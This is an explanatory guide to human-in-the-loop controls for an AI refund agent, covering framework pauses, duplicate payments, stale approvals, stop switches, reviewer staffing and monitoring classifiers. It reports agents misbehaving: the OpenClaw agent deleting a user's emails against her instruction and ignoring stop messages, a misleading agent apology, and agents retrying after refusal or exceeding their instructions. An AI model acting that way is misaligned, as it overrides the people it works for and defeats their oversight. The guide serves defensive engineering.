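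Releasing the process matters when reviews take hours. Temporal makes software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. Its *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes an agent that can wait for days without using computing resources. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open standards, describes the same approach for connections between agents and tools. Servers that used to hold the connection open while a person decided can now save the state, close the connection and resume on any machine. The shop's web page, which times out after ten seconds, could therefore tell the customer that the refund is under review and close the request normally.

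### Where each framework resumes

In LangGraph, a developer pauses a run by calling the `interrupt` function. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the software then saves the state under a thread identifier and waits indefinitely. Resuming the run requires the same identifier, since a new one starts an empty thread. LangGraph then reruns the whole step from the beginning, not from the line where it paused, and this time `interrupt` returns the reviewer's answer.

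LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. If a team adds a pause to old code that catches every error around its tool calls, that code also catches the pause, and the run never stops for review. LangGraph also matches answers to questions within a step by their order. If a step asks two questions and the code skips the first on the second pass, Okafor's yes to a €20 voucher could approve a €240 refund.

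In OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers set pauses on individual tools. A developer marks the refund tool as needing approval, or supplies a function that decides from the arguments whether a call needs it, for example because the amount exceeds €200. When a call needs approval, the SDK records the request without running the tool. At the end of the turn, it returns all pending requests with a state that the shop can save as text. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to resume the same run from that state rather than start a new turn. The run then continues where it stopped. If several requests are pending, the shop can resume with only some of them decided, and the run pauses again for the rest.

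Temporal keeps a history of each run and can use it to rebuild the run after a crash. In its example, the waiting run stores the number of the pending request and ignores a decision with any other number. Microsoft's framework saves a checkpoint at the end of each round of work. If a machine fails midway through a round, the last checkpoint is from before that round, so the round's actions may run again.

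| Framework | Where the run continues | What the shop needs to resume it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | At the beginning of the step that paused | The thread identifier |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | At the held tool call | The saved state and the agent that started the run |
| Temporal | At the wait, once a matching decision arrives | The run and request identifiers |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | After the last completed round | The checkpoint's identifier and access to its storage |

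### How a pause can pay a refund twice

Suppose a customer complains about two parcels, one worth €35 and one worth €240. The shop's developers add a LangGraph pause to the step that handles both:

```
pay_refund(35)                          # no approval needed
approved = interrupt("Refund €240?")    # the run stops here
if approved:
    pay_refund(240)
```

At 14:02 the step pays €35 and pauses for approval. At 14:09 Okafor approves the €240 refund, and LangGraph runs the step again from its first line. The step pays another €35, gets Okafor's answer from `interrupt` and pays the €240. The customer receives €310 instead of €275. If the step had a second pause, it would pay the €35 three times. The code looks correct, and a test won't find the fault unless it resumes a paused run.

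One way to avoid repeating side effects on resume is to move them after the pause or into a separate step. LangChain recommends both, but in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a team complains that splitting each step in two feels like needless boilerplate. The team found an internal flag that shows whether a step is resuming, but judged it unsuitable for product code because it also turns on during ordinary retries.

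Rearranging the code doesn't help if the machine crashes after the payment but before LangGraph records that the step is complete. The shop needs the refund to be idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. It can do this with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same whenever the software repeats a request. If the €35 refund is the second tool call in run 58300, its key could be `58300-2`. The first time the payment service receives this key, it stores the key, pays €35 and stores the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again.

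The key has to identify the intended action. If the code generates a new random key on every pass, the service treats the repeated request as a separate refund. If the key is made from the order number and amount, and one order contains two lost parcels worth €35 each, the service would refuse the second legitimate refund. The service should also reject a known key that arrives with a different amount. If it deletes keys after 24 hours, a run that resumes after a weekend can still pay twice, so the shop has to keep keys for at least as long as a run can wait.

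Two reviewers can also cause duplicates by deciding the same request at the same moment, one approving and one refusing. Cressler (2026), in *How to add human-in-the-loop controls to AI agents*, describes a safeguard in the framework sold by her company, Agno. The database accepts a decision only while the request is still marked pending, so the second decision fails.

A short test covers most of these faults. cynarski.dev's *Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026), a set of developer notes, warns that approval failures are silent and recommends checking that an approved action executes once, a rejected action never executes, and later turns in the conversation don't repeat an approved action. For a LangGraph agent, the shop should also count the actions before the pause.

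### When an approval goes stale

Okafor approves a €240 refund at 10:00, but the machine that resumes paused runs is down until 14:00. At 11:30 the customer phones, and a colleague settles the complaint by bank transfer. When the machine recovers, it finds Okafor's approval and pays the customer again. The idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the bank transfer didn't use it.

The risk grows with the delay. Suppose 1% of customers with a pending refund get their money some other way each hour. If all 60 large refunds a day waited four hours, 3.9% would be out of date, or more than two a day. At a typical delay of seven minutes, about one refund would be out of date every two weeks.

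To guard against this, the shop should first tie each approval to the exact request by storing the run, order, amount, card and rule version with it, then comparing them with the request just before payment. If any have changed, Okafor has to decide again. The OpenAI SDK has an option that undermines this by approving a tool for the rest of the run, and the saved state preserves that choice. If Okafor used it for the €240 refund, the agent could later request a €2,000 refund in the same run without needing a new approval. When an agent operates a computer's mouse and keyboard, one approval can also cover a batch of actions, so the review screen has to show all of them.

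LangGraph lets a reviewer edit a request before resuming the run. If Okafor lowers the refund to €200, she has approved a different request, so the audit trail should contain both amounts. Where a separate system handles approvals, LangChain advises treating a changed request as a new job. It also advises using the resume message only to signal that the operator has returned. The run then has to look up the decision in the approval system and pause again if there isn't one. Agno documents a similar arrangement, in which the client resumes the run without resending the decision, so a faulty client can't turn a pending request into an approved one just by resuming.

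An approval should also expire. Thirty minutes would suit the refund agent, which normally pays within seconds of the decision. An expired approval goes back to the reviewer, so a very short limit would create extra work every time a machine restarts.

The last protection is to recheck the facts. LangChain advises reading prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before making any change. The shop would check for other payments on the order, a new fraud flag and a change in the refund rule. A colleague could still pay the customer in the second between the check and the refund. The payment service can refuse any refund that would take the total refunded above the order's price, but this only works if bank transfers appear in the same ledger. Software also can't recheck facts that nobody recorded, so if the customer agreed by phone to accept a replacement and nobody made a note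 of it, only the expiry offers any protection.

### When nobody answers

By default, a paused LangGraph agent waits indefinitely to be resumed, which AWS lists among the mistakes to avoid. If the agent is handling a refund and no one resumes it, the customer has in effect been refused without being told.

Vendors' example code differs widely in how long an agent waits for a reviewer. Temporal's agent stops waiting after five minutes and ends without acting. One example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24, while another stops waiting after seven days. These are sample values, and neither company claims to have tested them. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed (refusing the action) if a review times out. AWS suggests either a backup reviewer or a safe default.

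The safe default depends on the action. The shop has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistake, and ask whether staff could reverse the mistake in the morning.

| Action | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change of payout details | Escalate, then refuse and keep the old account | A day's delay costs little, but the money may be unrecoverable |
| Refund above €200 | Escalate, then offer store credit | The shop can cancel the credit until the customer spends it |
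| Refund from €50 to €200, held for a random check | Proceed and review later | At a 1% error rate and €100 per error, the expected loss is €1 |
| Unusual message to a customer | Save a draft and send a standard acknowledgement | Nobody can unsend the message |
| Temporary freeze on an account that may be stolen | Proceed and review later | Waiting helps the thief, and staff can lift the freeze |

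As the freeze shows, refusing isn't always the cautious choice. But if unanswered requests go through, a fraudster who discovers this will send them at three in the morning, so the shop should limit the total that can go out this way each night.

The timer has to survive a restart, as Temporal's does, or a crash will turn a 30-minute limit into an indefinite wait. The software also has to handle late answers. If Okafor approves a refund after the customer has accepted store credit, the request should already be marked as expired so that the database rejects her decision.

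### Runs in progress when the pause is introduced

On the day the shop introduces the pause, some runs will have started under the old rules. Their average number is easy to estimate:

runs in progress = runs started per day × average length in days

Suppose the shop starts 1,200 runs a day. If 1,140 of them take two minutes each, only one or two short runs are in progress at any moment. If the other 60 each wait two days for a customer to send a photo, 120 such runs are in progress. The shop can let the short runs finish, but it has to decide what to do with the long ones.

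The shop can let all 120 runs finish under the old rules without disturbing anyone. If 5% of them lead to a refund above €200, six large refunds will go out without review. That may be acceptable for refunds but not for payout changes. Moving the runs to the new rules at a checkpoint brings these actions under review, but the new code has to work with the old state. Ending a run is simplest if it has changed nothing yet, because the shop can restart it from the original complaint. A run that has already paid the refund and only has to send a message should finish.

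The software needs a version marker to tell the groups apart. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* identifies each version of the code by a build ID. A "pinned" run stays on the version where it started until it finishes, while an "auto-upgrade" run moves to new code as the company rolls it out. According to Temporal's *Sunset and garbage collection*, a version that no longer accepts new runs is "draining" while it still has open pinned runs. Once they have all closed, the version is "drained" and the company can switch off the old code.

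Auto-upgrade runs need a finer marker because Temporal rebuilds a run by replaying its history, and new code may not fit the old history. The consultancy ActiveWizards explains Temporal's solution, called patching. When a run first reaches the changed part of the code, Temporal writes a marker into its history. On a later replay, a run with the marker takes the new path, while a run that passed that point before the change takes the old one. So a run that hadn't yet reached the refund when the code changed gets the new pause.

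Temporal recommends that agents running for weeks stay pinned to one version until a natural boundary, then upgrade. These runs periodically close and restart with a fresh history, carrying their state over. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* lets them change versions at that point, though the feature is still experimental. An administrator can also force the change using a command in Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* that rewinds a run to an earlier event and continues it on another version. The run may repeat anything it did after that event, so a repeated refund needs its original idempotency key.

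Other frameworks leave more of this to the developer. OpenAI recommends storing a version number for the shop's own code with each saved run, and installing two versions of the SDK side by side if necessary. codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)*, an unofficial guide, says each checkpoint contains a hash of the workflow's structure, which the software checks when it restores the run. Adding a pause as a new step would probably change that hash, so old checkpoints might not load. The shop should try restoring a copy of an old run before it removes the old code.

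### The email agent that didn't stop

According to PC Gamer, Summer Yue posted on 23 February 2026 about an agent deleting her email. Yue is director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on a Mac mini in her home. Her own account is the best source, and Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes it at length.

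Yue had used the agent on a small test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes.

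No outsider appears to have examined the machine, so the explanation is Yue's own. The figure of "hundreds" of emails comes from the agent's apology, in which the agent also claimed that it remembered her rule and had violated it. That claim conflicts with her account of compaction and, like the Replit agent's explanation, is weak evidence of the cause. Her account of how the agent was stopped is more reliable, because she saw that her messages failed to stop it and that killing it worked.

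OpenClaw did have a stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded into the program. OpenClaw says a release soon afterwards added phrases such as "stop openclaw", "please stop" and an exact "do not do that", in several languages. But the phrase has to be the whole message. "Please stop deleting my emails" wouldn't match, so it would go to the model as more text to interpret. Strict matching keeps the agent from stopping when someone mentions a bus stop, but a frightened person has to remember the exact words.

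Huang (2026) observes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that Yue's instruction was the oversight mechanism, and that it had no effect. After the incident, the agent saved her rule to a memory file. The saved rule should survive compaction, but the model still has to follow it. A stop switch has to work even if the model has lost the instruction, misunderstands it or is following a fraudster's instructions.

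### Building the stop switch

The shop's switch should act on the places where software can refuse an action. One button, usable from a phone, could do the following:

1. Block the agent's tool calls at the gateway and revoke its payment key.
2. Mark every running and paused run as cancelled in the database.
3. Refuse to start new runs.
4. Kill the agent's processes.

Blocking comes first because it works even if nobody can reach the agent's machine. If a faulty agent issues a €195 refund every two seconds, taking five minutes to find the right computer costs €29,250. Revoking the key may not take effect at once if the payment service accepts temporary tokens until they expire, which is a reason to block at the gateway too.

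Killing the processes worked for Yue, but it isn't enough by itself, because software that resumes safely after a crash may treat a killed process as a crash. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, a later release, resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This improves reliability, but a user who kills the program in an emergency may find the task running again when the program restarts. Marking runs as cancelled prevents this if the software checks for the mark before it resumes anything.

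In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a design that makes such a switch easier to build. The model only proposes actions, and the host application authorises and executes them. For irreversible actions, the design calls for confirmation, cancellation where the tool supports it, and refusal if the control fails. Jin, Jiao and Tong don't claim that this guarantees safety, and the design can't stop a payment that has already left the host.

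A pause can't replace the switch, because it covers only the actions its rule selects and depends on the harness working properly. The switch shouldn't be the usual way to hold one doubtful refund, because it would interrupt every other customer's run. Anyone on duty should be able to use the switch without fear of blame for a false alarm. A false alarm costs the shop about €75 an hour in manual work, based on the earlier estimate of €1,800 a day.

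### Half-finished work

When somebody presses the switch, some runs will be between two actions. Staff can find them by comparing the audit trail with the payment ledger. Some of these runs need a compensating action, which offsets an earlier one.

| State of the run when it stopped | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| Refund held for approval | Decide it by hand, since nobody has paid anything |
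| Refund sent, but no result recorded | Look up its idempotency key at the payment service before trying again |
| Refund paid, but customer not told | Send the message |
| Refund paid to the wrong person | Ask for the money back, or write it off |
| Payout details wrongly changed, but not yet used | Restore the old account before the nightly payments |

Finishing the work is often better than reversing it. If the customer was owed €240 and has received it, taking the money back because the run stopped before sending the message would make things worse.

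A compensating action can also do new harm, for instance if staff restore an old account after the customer has phoned to register a different one. Corrections need the same protections as the original actions, including a check of the current facts and a key that stops a correction script from paying twice.

How much needs repair after a run is stopped depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone and on their order. Yue's agent reported moving emails to the trash and the archive, where mail services usually let people recover them for a time. If it had deleted them permanently, she could not have restored them. The refund agent should do its lookups and checks first and pay last, so that most interrupted runs leave no payment to reverse.

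Before restarting the agent, the shop should cancel every approval given before the stop. Staff will have settled some of the approved complaints by hand while the agent was stopped, and the agent would otherwise pay those customers again.

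## How many reviewers are needed, and what must a handover tell them?

Every paused run waits for a reviewer like Okafor, so before the shop enforces the rule, it has to work out how many reviewers it needs. With reviews averaging three minutes, the number of reviewers depends mostly on the threshold.

| Refunds reviewed | Number per day | Review time per day | Paid time at 75% utilisation | Eight-hour shifts per day |
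|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 60 hours | 80 hours | 10 |
| Above €50 | 300 | 15 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 |
| Above €200 | 60 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 0.5 |

Utilisation is the share of paid time that reviewers spend reviewing. The remaining quarter covers breaks, training and difficult cases, and keeps the queue short. Somebody who works 220 days a year covers only 60% of the year, so the shop would need about 17 employees to fill ten shifts every day.

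If the shop reviews only large refunds and phones customers about the ten payout changes, the work takes 4 hours 40 minutes a day, which fits into one shift. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would take three shifts a day and five employees for the same amount of work. The shop would do better to give night reviews to support staff who are already on duty, or to let the requests wait until morning.

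Reviewing every refund would defeat the purpose of the agent, since staff could pay a refund by hand in the same three minutes. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, makes the general point that a tool can pay for itself under full review if checking its output costs much less than producing it, as when software copies fields from a form, but not if checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

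The shop also can't work out its staffing from the agent's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 1,200 refunds, that difference would be 115 reviews, or nearly six hours a day. Some systems may need less review because their mistakes are easier to pick out in advance.

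### How long requests wait

The 300 refunds above €50 are a good size for showing how a queue behaves, even though most of them aren't worth a reviewer's time at the assumed error rate. Suppose they arrive at random during an eight-hour day, at an average of 37.5 an hour. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. Each reviewer handles 20 an hour. The average wait before a review begins is then:

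mean wait = C ÷ (requests the reviewers can handle per hour − requests arriving per hour)

C is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. It comes from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. For two reviewers, the formula is:

C = B ÷ (1 + a + B), where B = (a²/2) ÷ (1 − a/2)

The value of a is hourly arrivals divided by one reviewer's hourly capacity, or 37.5 ÷ 20 = 1.875. That makes B about 28.1 and C about 0.91. Two reviewers can handle 40 requests an hour, 2.5 more than arrive, so the mean wait is 0.91 ÷ 2.5 = 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.

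| Reviewers | Time spent reviewing | Chance that all are busy | Spare capacity per hour | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | None | Grows all day |
| 2 | 94% | 91% | 2.5 | 22 minutes |
| 3 | 62.5% | 39% | 22.5 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 47% | 14% | 42.5 | 12 seconds |

Adding a third reviewer increases total capacity by 50% but multiplies spare capacity by nine. Waits rise steeply when reviewers are busy nearly all the time, because they can't save idle time for later. If nobody needs a decision at ten o'clock, those minutes are lost, and when five requests arrive together at eleven, two reviewers have almost no spare time to catch up. If the average review took just 12 seconds longer, two reviewers would have no spare capacity, and the queue would keep growing.

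The 22 minutes is a long-run average, which a queue this close to its limit takes days to reach. If the reviewers start each morning with an empty queue, the average over the day is closer to 13 minutes, by a standard approximation. About ten requests would still be waiting at closing time.

Bursts make waits longer, even if the daily total stays the same. Suppose half of the 300 requests arrive in the first two hours. Three reviewers can handle 120 of those 150, so 30 are left over and the last waits half an hour. Two reviewers would have 70 left over, and the last would wait an hour and three quarters. Many bursts have a single cause, such as a courier losing a van full of parcels or an update that makes the agent request strange refunds, and the formula doesn't account for that. The shop should decide in advance what to do when the queue passes, say, 20 requests, such as calling in support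 staff or stopping the agent from taking new complaints.

The formula also assumes that reviewers spend just as long on each case when the queue is growing. In practice they can shorten the queue by reading less, and waiting times will then look acceptable. The shop should track both review times and waiting times.

### What the reviewer sees

The handover should let Okafor decide without searching through other systems. For the €240 refund, it might look like this:

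| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay €240 for order 61877 to the original card |
| Current state | Order total €240, nothing refunded so far, no other request open |
| Reason for the hold | Refund above €200, rule version 4 |
| Evidence the agent didn't write | The customer's complaint, the order record and the courier's tracking data |
| If refused | No payment; the customer gets a message with a contact at the shop |
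| Deadline | 14:32, then a backup reviewer, then an offer of store credit |
| Options | Approve, edit the amount, refuse or escalate |

The evidence needs the most care because the agent's own account of its reasons is unreliable. The harness should therefore fetch the order and tracking records directly and show them unedited, with the complaint labelled as the customer's claim. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution for a model that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The reviewing model gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tools' results. Anthropic found that adding these made the model worse at spotting actions the user had not authorised.

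An AI's answer can sway people too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. If the shop shows reviewers the agent's explanation at all, it should show them the records first.

The handover has to describe the exact action by its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. "Update account" is just as unclear a description of a payout change. Okafor needs to see the old and new accounts, whether the customer was logged in, and whether other customers have recently switched to the same account.

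*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary. A reviewer at the shop who refuses a refund should therefore specify whether the refusal covers only this amount or any refund on the order, and the gateway should enforce it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer hands over to a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The refund agent has far fewer legitimate alternatives, so the shop could end the run after a second attempt on a refused order.

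A better display may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they had to read a long list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

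### Shift changes and the authority to refuse

Requests should belong to a queue, not to one reviewer. If Okafor opens a request at 16:55 and goes home at 17:00, a colleague must be able to take it over. The software can return a request to the queue after ten minutes without activity, without resetting its deadline. Okafor should leave a note of what she has checked and what she has promised the customer, but the note mustn't count as an approval. A 15-minute overlap between shifts gives reviewers time to discuss difficult cases, and costs €7.50 per reviewer at €30 an hour.

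Payout changes show why the notes matter. Suppose Okafor leaves a voicemail at 16:50 on the number the shop has on file, and somebody calls back at 17:20 to confirm the new account. The next reviewer needs to know about the voicemail but shouldn't trust the incoming call. Calling the number on file again takes a minute and stops a fraudster who guessed that the shop would check.

A reviewer also has to be free to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says overseers should know they may override the system, should train on cases known to be wrong, and shouldn't suffer professionally for overriding it when their employer measures throughput. If the shop judges Okafor by cases per hour, a refusal that takes ten minutes to investigate means three fewer ordinary reviews, so she will learn to approve. The shop could let her refuse a refund of any size but approve only those up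 to €1,000, with larger ones going to a manager. Escalating a case shouldn't count against her either.

She also needs a clear idea of the job. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results, which is careful but takes as long as grading without the AI. Okafor's instructions could list three things to check: whether the shop owes the customer money, whether the amount is right, and whether the account is the customer's.

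### How many errors reviewers catch

Many companies rely on people to catch their agents' mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Recent experiments suggest that people miss too many errors to be relied on this heavily.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the code is correct.

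Programming skill made a difference, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, no doubt partly because fixing a defect takes time.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions by a personal assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, spending about eight seconds on each decision. This figure may understate their judgement, because they may have wanted some of the extra actions. Thirty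 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. They blocked about 68% of the other six.

The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was comparing its own product with manual approval, so it had an interest in a low human score. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk.

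The shop can use these rates to judge whether review pays for itself. On refunds above €200, Okafor has to catch half the errors to cover her cost of €30 an hour. Review pays for itself at a catch rate of 59.6%, but it prevents only €23 of losses an hour at 39% and €8 at 13.6%. These rates may not apply to refunds, so the shop will have to measure its own.

Over longer periods, workload seems to reduce scrutiny. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

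| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra reviews were therefore silent approvals. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He et al. caution that many defects don't lead to a reversal, and that one company with generous AI budgets may not be typical.

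*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker pattern in public code from 224 organisations. People usually reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

The experiments lasted one session at most, so they can't show how a reviewer performs after six months with the same agent. The code-review data cover 28 months but don't include people approving live payments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual work. In their survey of network and IT operations, Bilal and colleagues propose that evaluations of agents measure human intervention as well as safety and recovery.

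### Keeping approval from becoming routine

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence for the common objection that human approval turns into routine clicking. If 1% of the shop's refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same caution applies to Anthropic's report that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account.

Other evidence for the objection is harder to dismiss. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they can be critical when a decision seems worth their attention, but about 62% have turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This evidence and the testers' decline after 50 prompts suggest that the objection is largely right about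 frequent prompts that people answer in seconds. It is less clear whether it applies to reviewing 60 refunds a day at three minutes each.

In Yan's test, asking users less often, the most obvious remedy, did not help them block more unrequested actions. A model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users spent about 12 seconds on each decision and blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than people who saw all 18. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worse, blocking about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Going from 18 prompts to ten is a small change, though, so the result is weak evidence about going from 1,200 reviews to 70. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested another way to reduce prompts, but with only 16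 people.

Choosing better which requests to send reviewers may help more than just sending fewer, because people tend to miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments on airport baggage. When 2% of images contain a target rather than 50%, searchers detect a smaller share of the targets, look at fewer objects and take less time to declare a bag clear. Okafor faces a similar problem if one large refund in 100 is wrong. A threshold of 0.6 on the fraud score from the earlier trial would send reviewers 15 requests a day, nearly half of them fraudulent. None of these studies tested such a filter on people who approve agents' actions.

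Airports also make threats more common by adding fake ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software, used at many airports, that projects recorded images of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. This gives screeners regular feedback, which they otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. The paper suggests that the extra threats and feedback could improve detection. Airports also use the results to measure performance.

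The shop could add three deliberately wrong refunds a day to the 60 large ones, which would add nine minutes of review. Okafor would then see about one wrong case in 17 instead of one in 100. After 20 working days she would have judged 60 planted cases. If she caught 45, her true catch rate would probably be between 63% and 84%. The gateway must block payment of a planted refund even if she approves it. The planted cases also have to resemble real errors, or she will learn to recognise them.

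Occasional tests might not keep reviewers alert for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall they did no better after a visible failure than before one. The result doesn't show that planting test cases works, but it is a reason to plant them every day rather than once a month.

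Automated first review has the most direct evidence, nearly all of it from Anthropic, which sells it. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers faced. A quick filter stops anything suspicious, and a slower reasoning step then reviews what the filter stopped. In an earlier test, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

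The experiment gives little reason to expect a person to catch what the classifier misses. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Combining the two would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and software apparently struggled with the same commands. A reviewer who phones the customer adds more, because the call provides information that the software doesn't have.

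Automated reviewers can also reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models on compliance tasks and found that elaborate records of how the work was done made some models do this. At the shop, such a reviewer would delay honest customers, so it needs testing on correct refunds as well as wrong ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The shop could let software refuse a payout change or pass it to a person, but let only the person approve it.

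The last remedy is to pay small refunds at once and review a random sample the next day. Nobody waits, so Okafor has no queue to rush through. Suppose she spends three hours a day checking 60 of the 1,140 refunds up to €200, and the shop investigates whenever she finds three or more errors. At the normal error rate of 1%, this would cause a false alarm about every six weeks. If a faulty update raised the rate to 5%, the chance of an alarm would be 58% after one day's sample and 83% after two. The shop would lose an extra €1,860 a day until the alarm. Checking all 1,140 refunds beforehand would cost €1,710 every day, whether or not there was a fault. Sampling suits these refunds because each error is small, but it doesn't suit payout changes.

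The sample of transcripts that people review has to be random. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week. Software filters and summarises these, and people then read roughly 50 of them. Those 50 may well be the most alarming cases, but they can't show how often the monitors miss something, because they all come from flagged transcripts.

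None of these studies tested sampled review of a working agent's actions, so the case for it depends on the arithmetic. That also assumes Okafor recognises every error in her sample. If she spots only half of them, a day's sample has about a 19% chance of revealing the faulty update. A colleague can check whether she misses errors by judging some of the same refunds without seeing her verdicts.

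## How can the changeover itself break production?

A control can do damage when it goes live, even if it passed its log-only trial and has enough reviewers. Some of the damage comes from paused runs, which can lead to problems such as duplicate payments and stale approvals. The rest comes from the system around the agent, for example when an old key still works, the agent misreports a refusal, or the gateway goes down.

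### Old routes around the new gateway

A forgotten retry script that still has the old payment key can pay refunds that no rule has checked, while the gateway's dashboard shows no problem. The early sign is a fall in the audit trail's coverage. A company that never calculates this coverage may first learn of the gap from someone outside the company. In the EMA survey, 3.5% of respondents most often first learned of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

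A new setting may also not apply to work already in progress. According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code manual, a session running in automatic mode used to stay in that mode until it ended, even if an administrator had turned the mode off. Newer versions apply the change to running sessions too. An administrator who tested the older version only on a new session would have thought the change was complete.

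Closing the old routes repeats the agent's earlier key switch for every other program, in four steps:

1. Find them. Start from the keys in the inventory, and use the payment service's access log to see which machines use each one.
2. Move the traffic. Switch one program at a time to the gateway, or to a key limited to that program's own job.
3. Watch for remaining use. Leave the old key working, but send its owner an alert whenever anything uses it.
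4. Revoke the key. Suspend it before deleting it, so that somebody can restore it within minutes if a forgotten job breaks.

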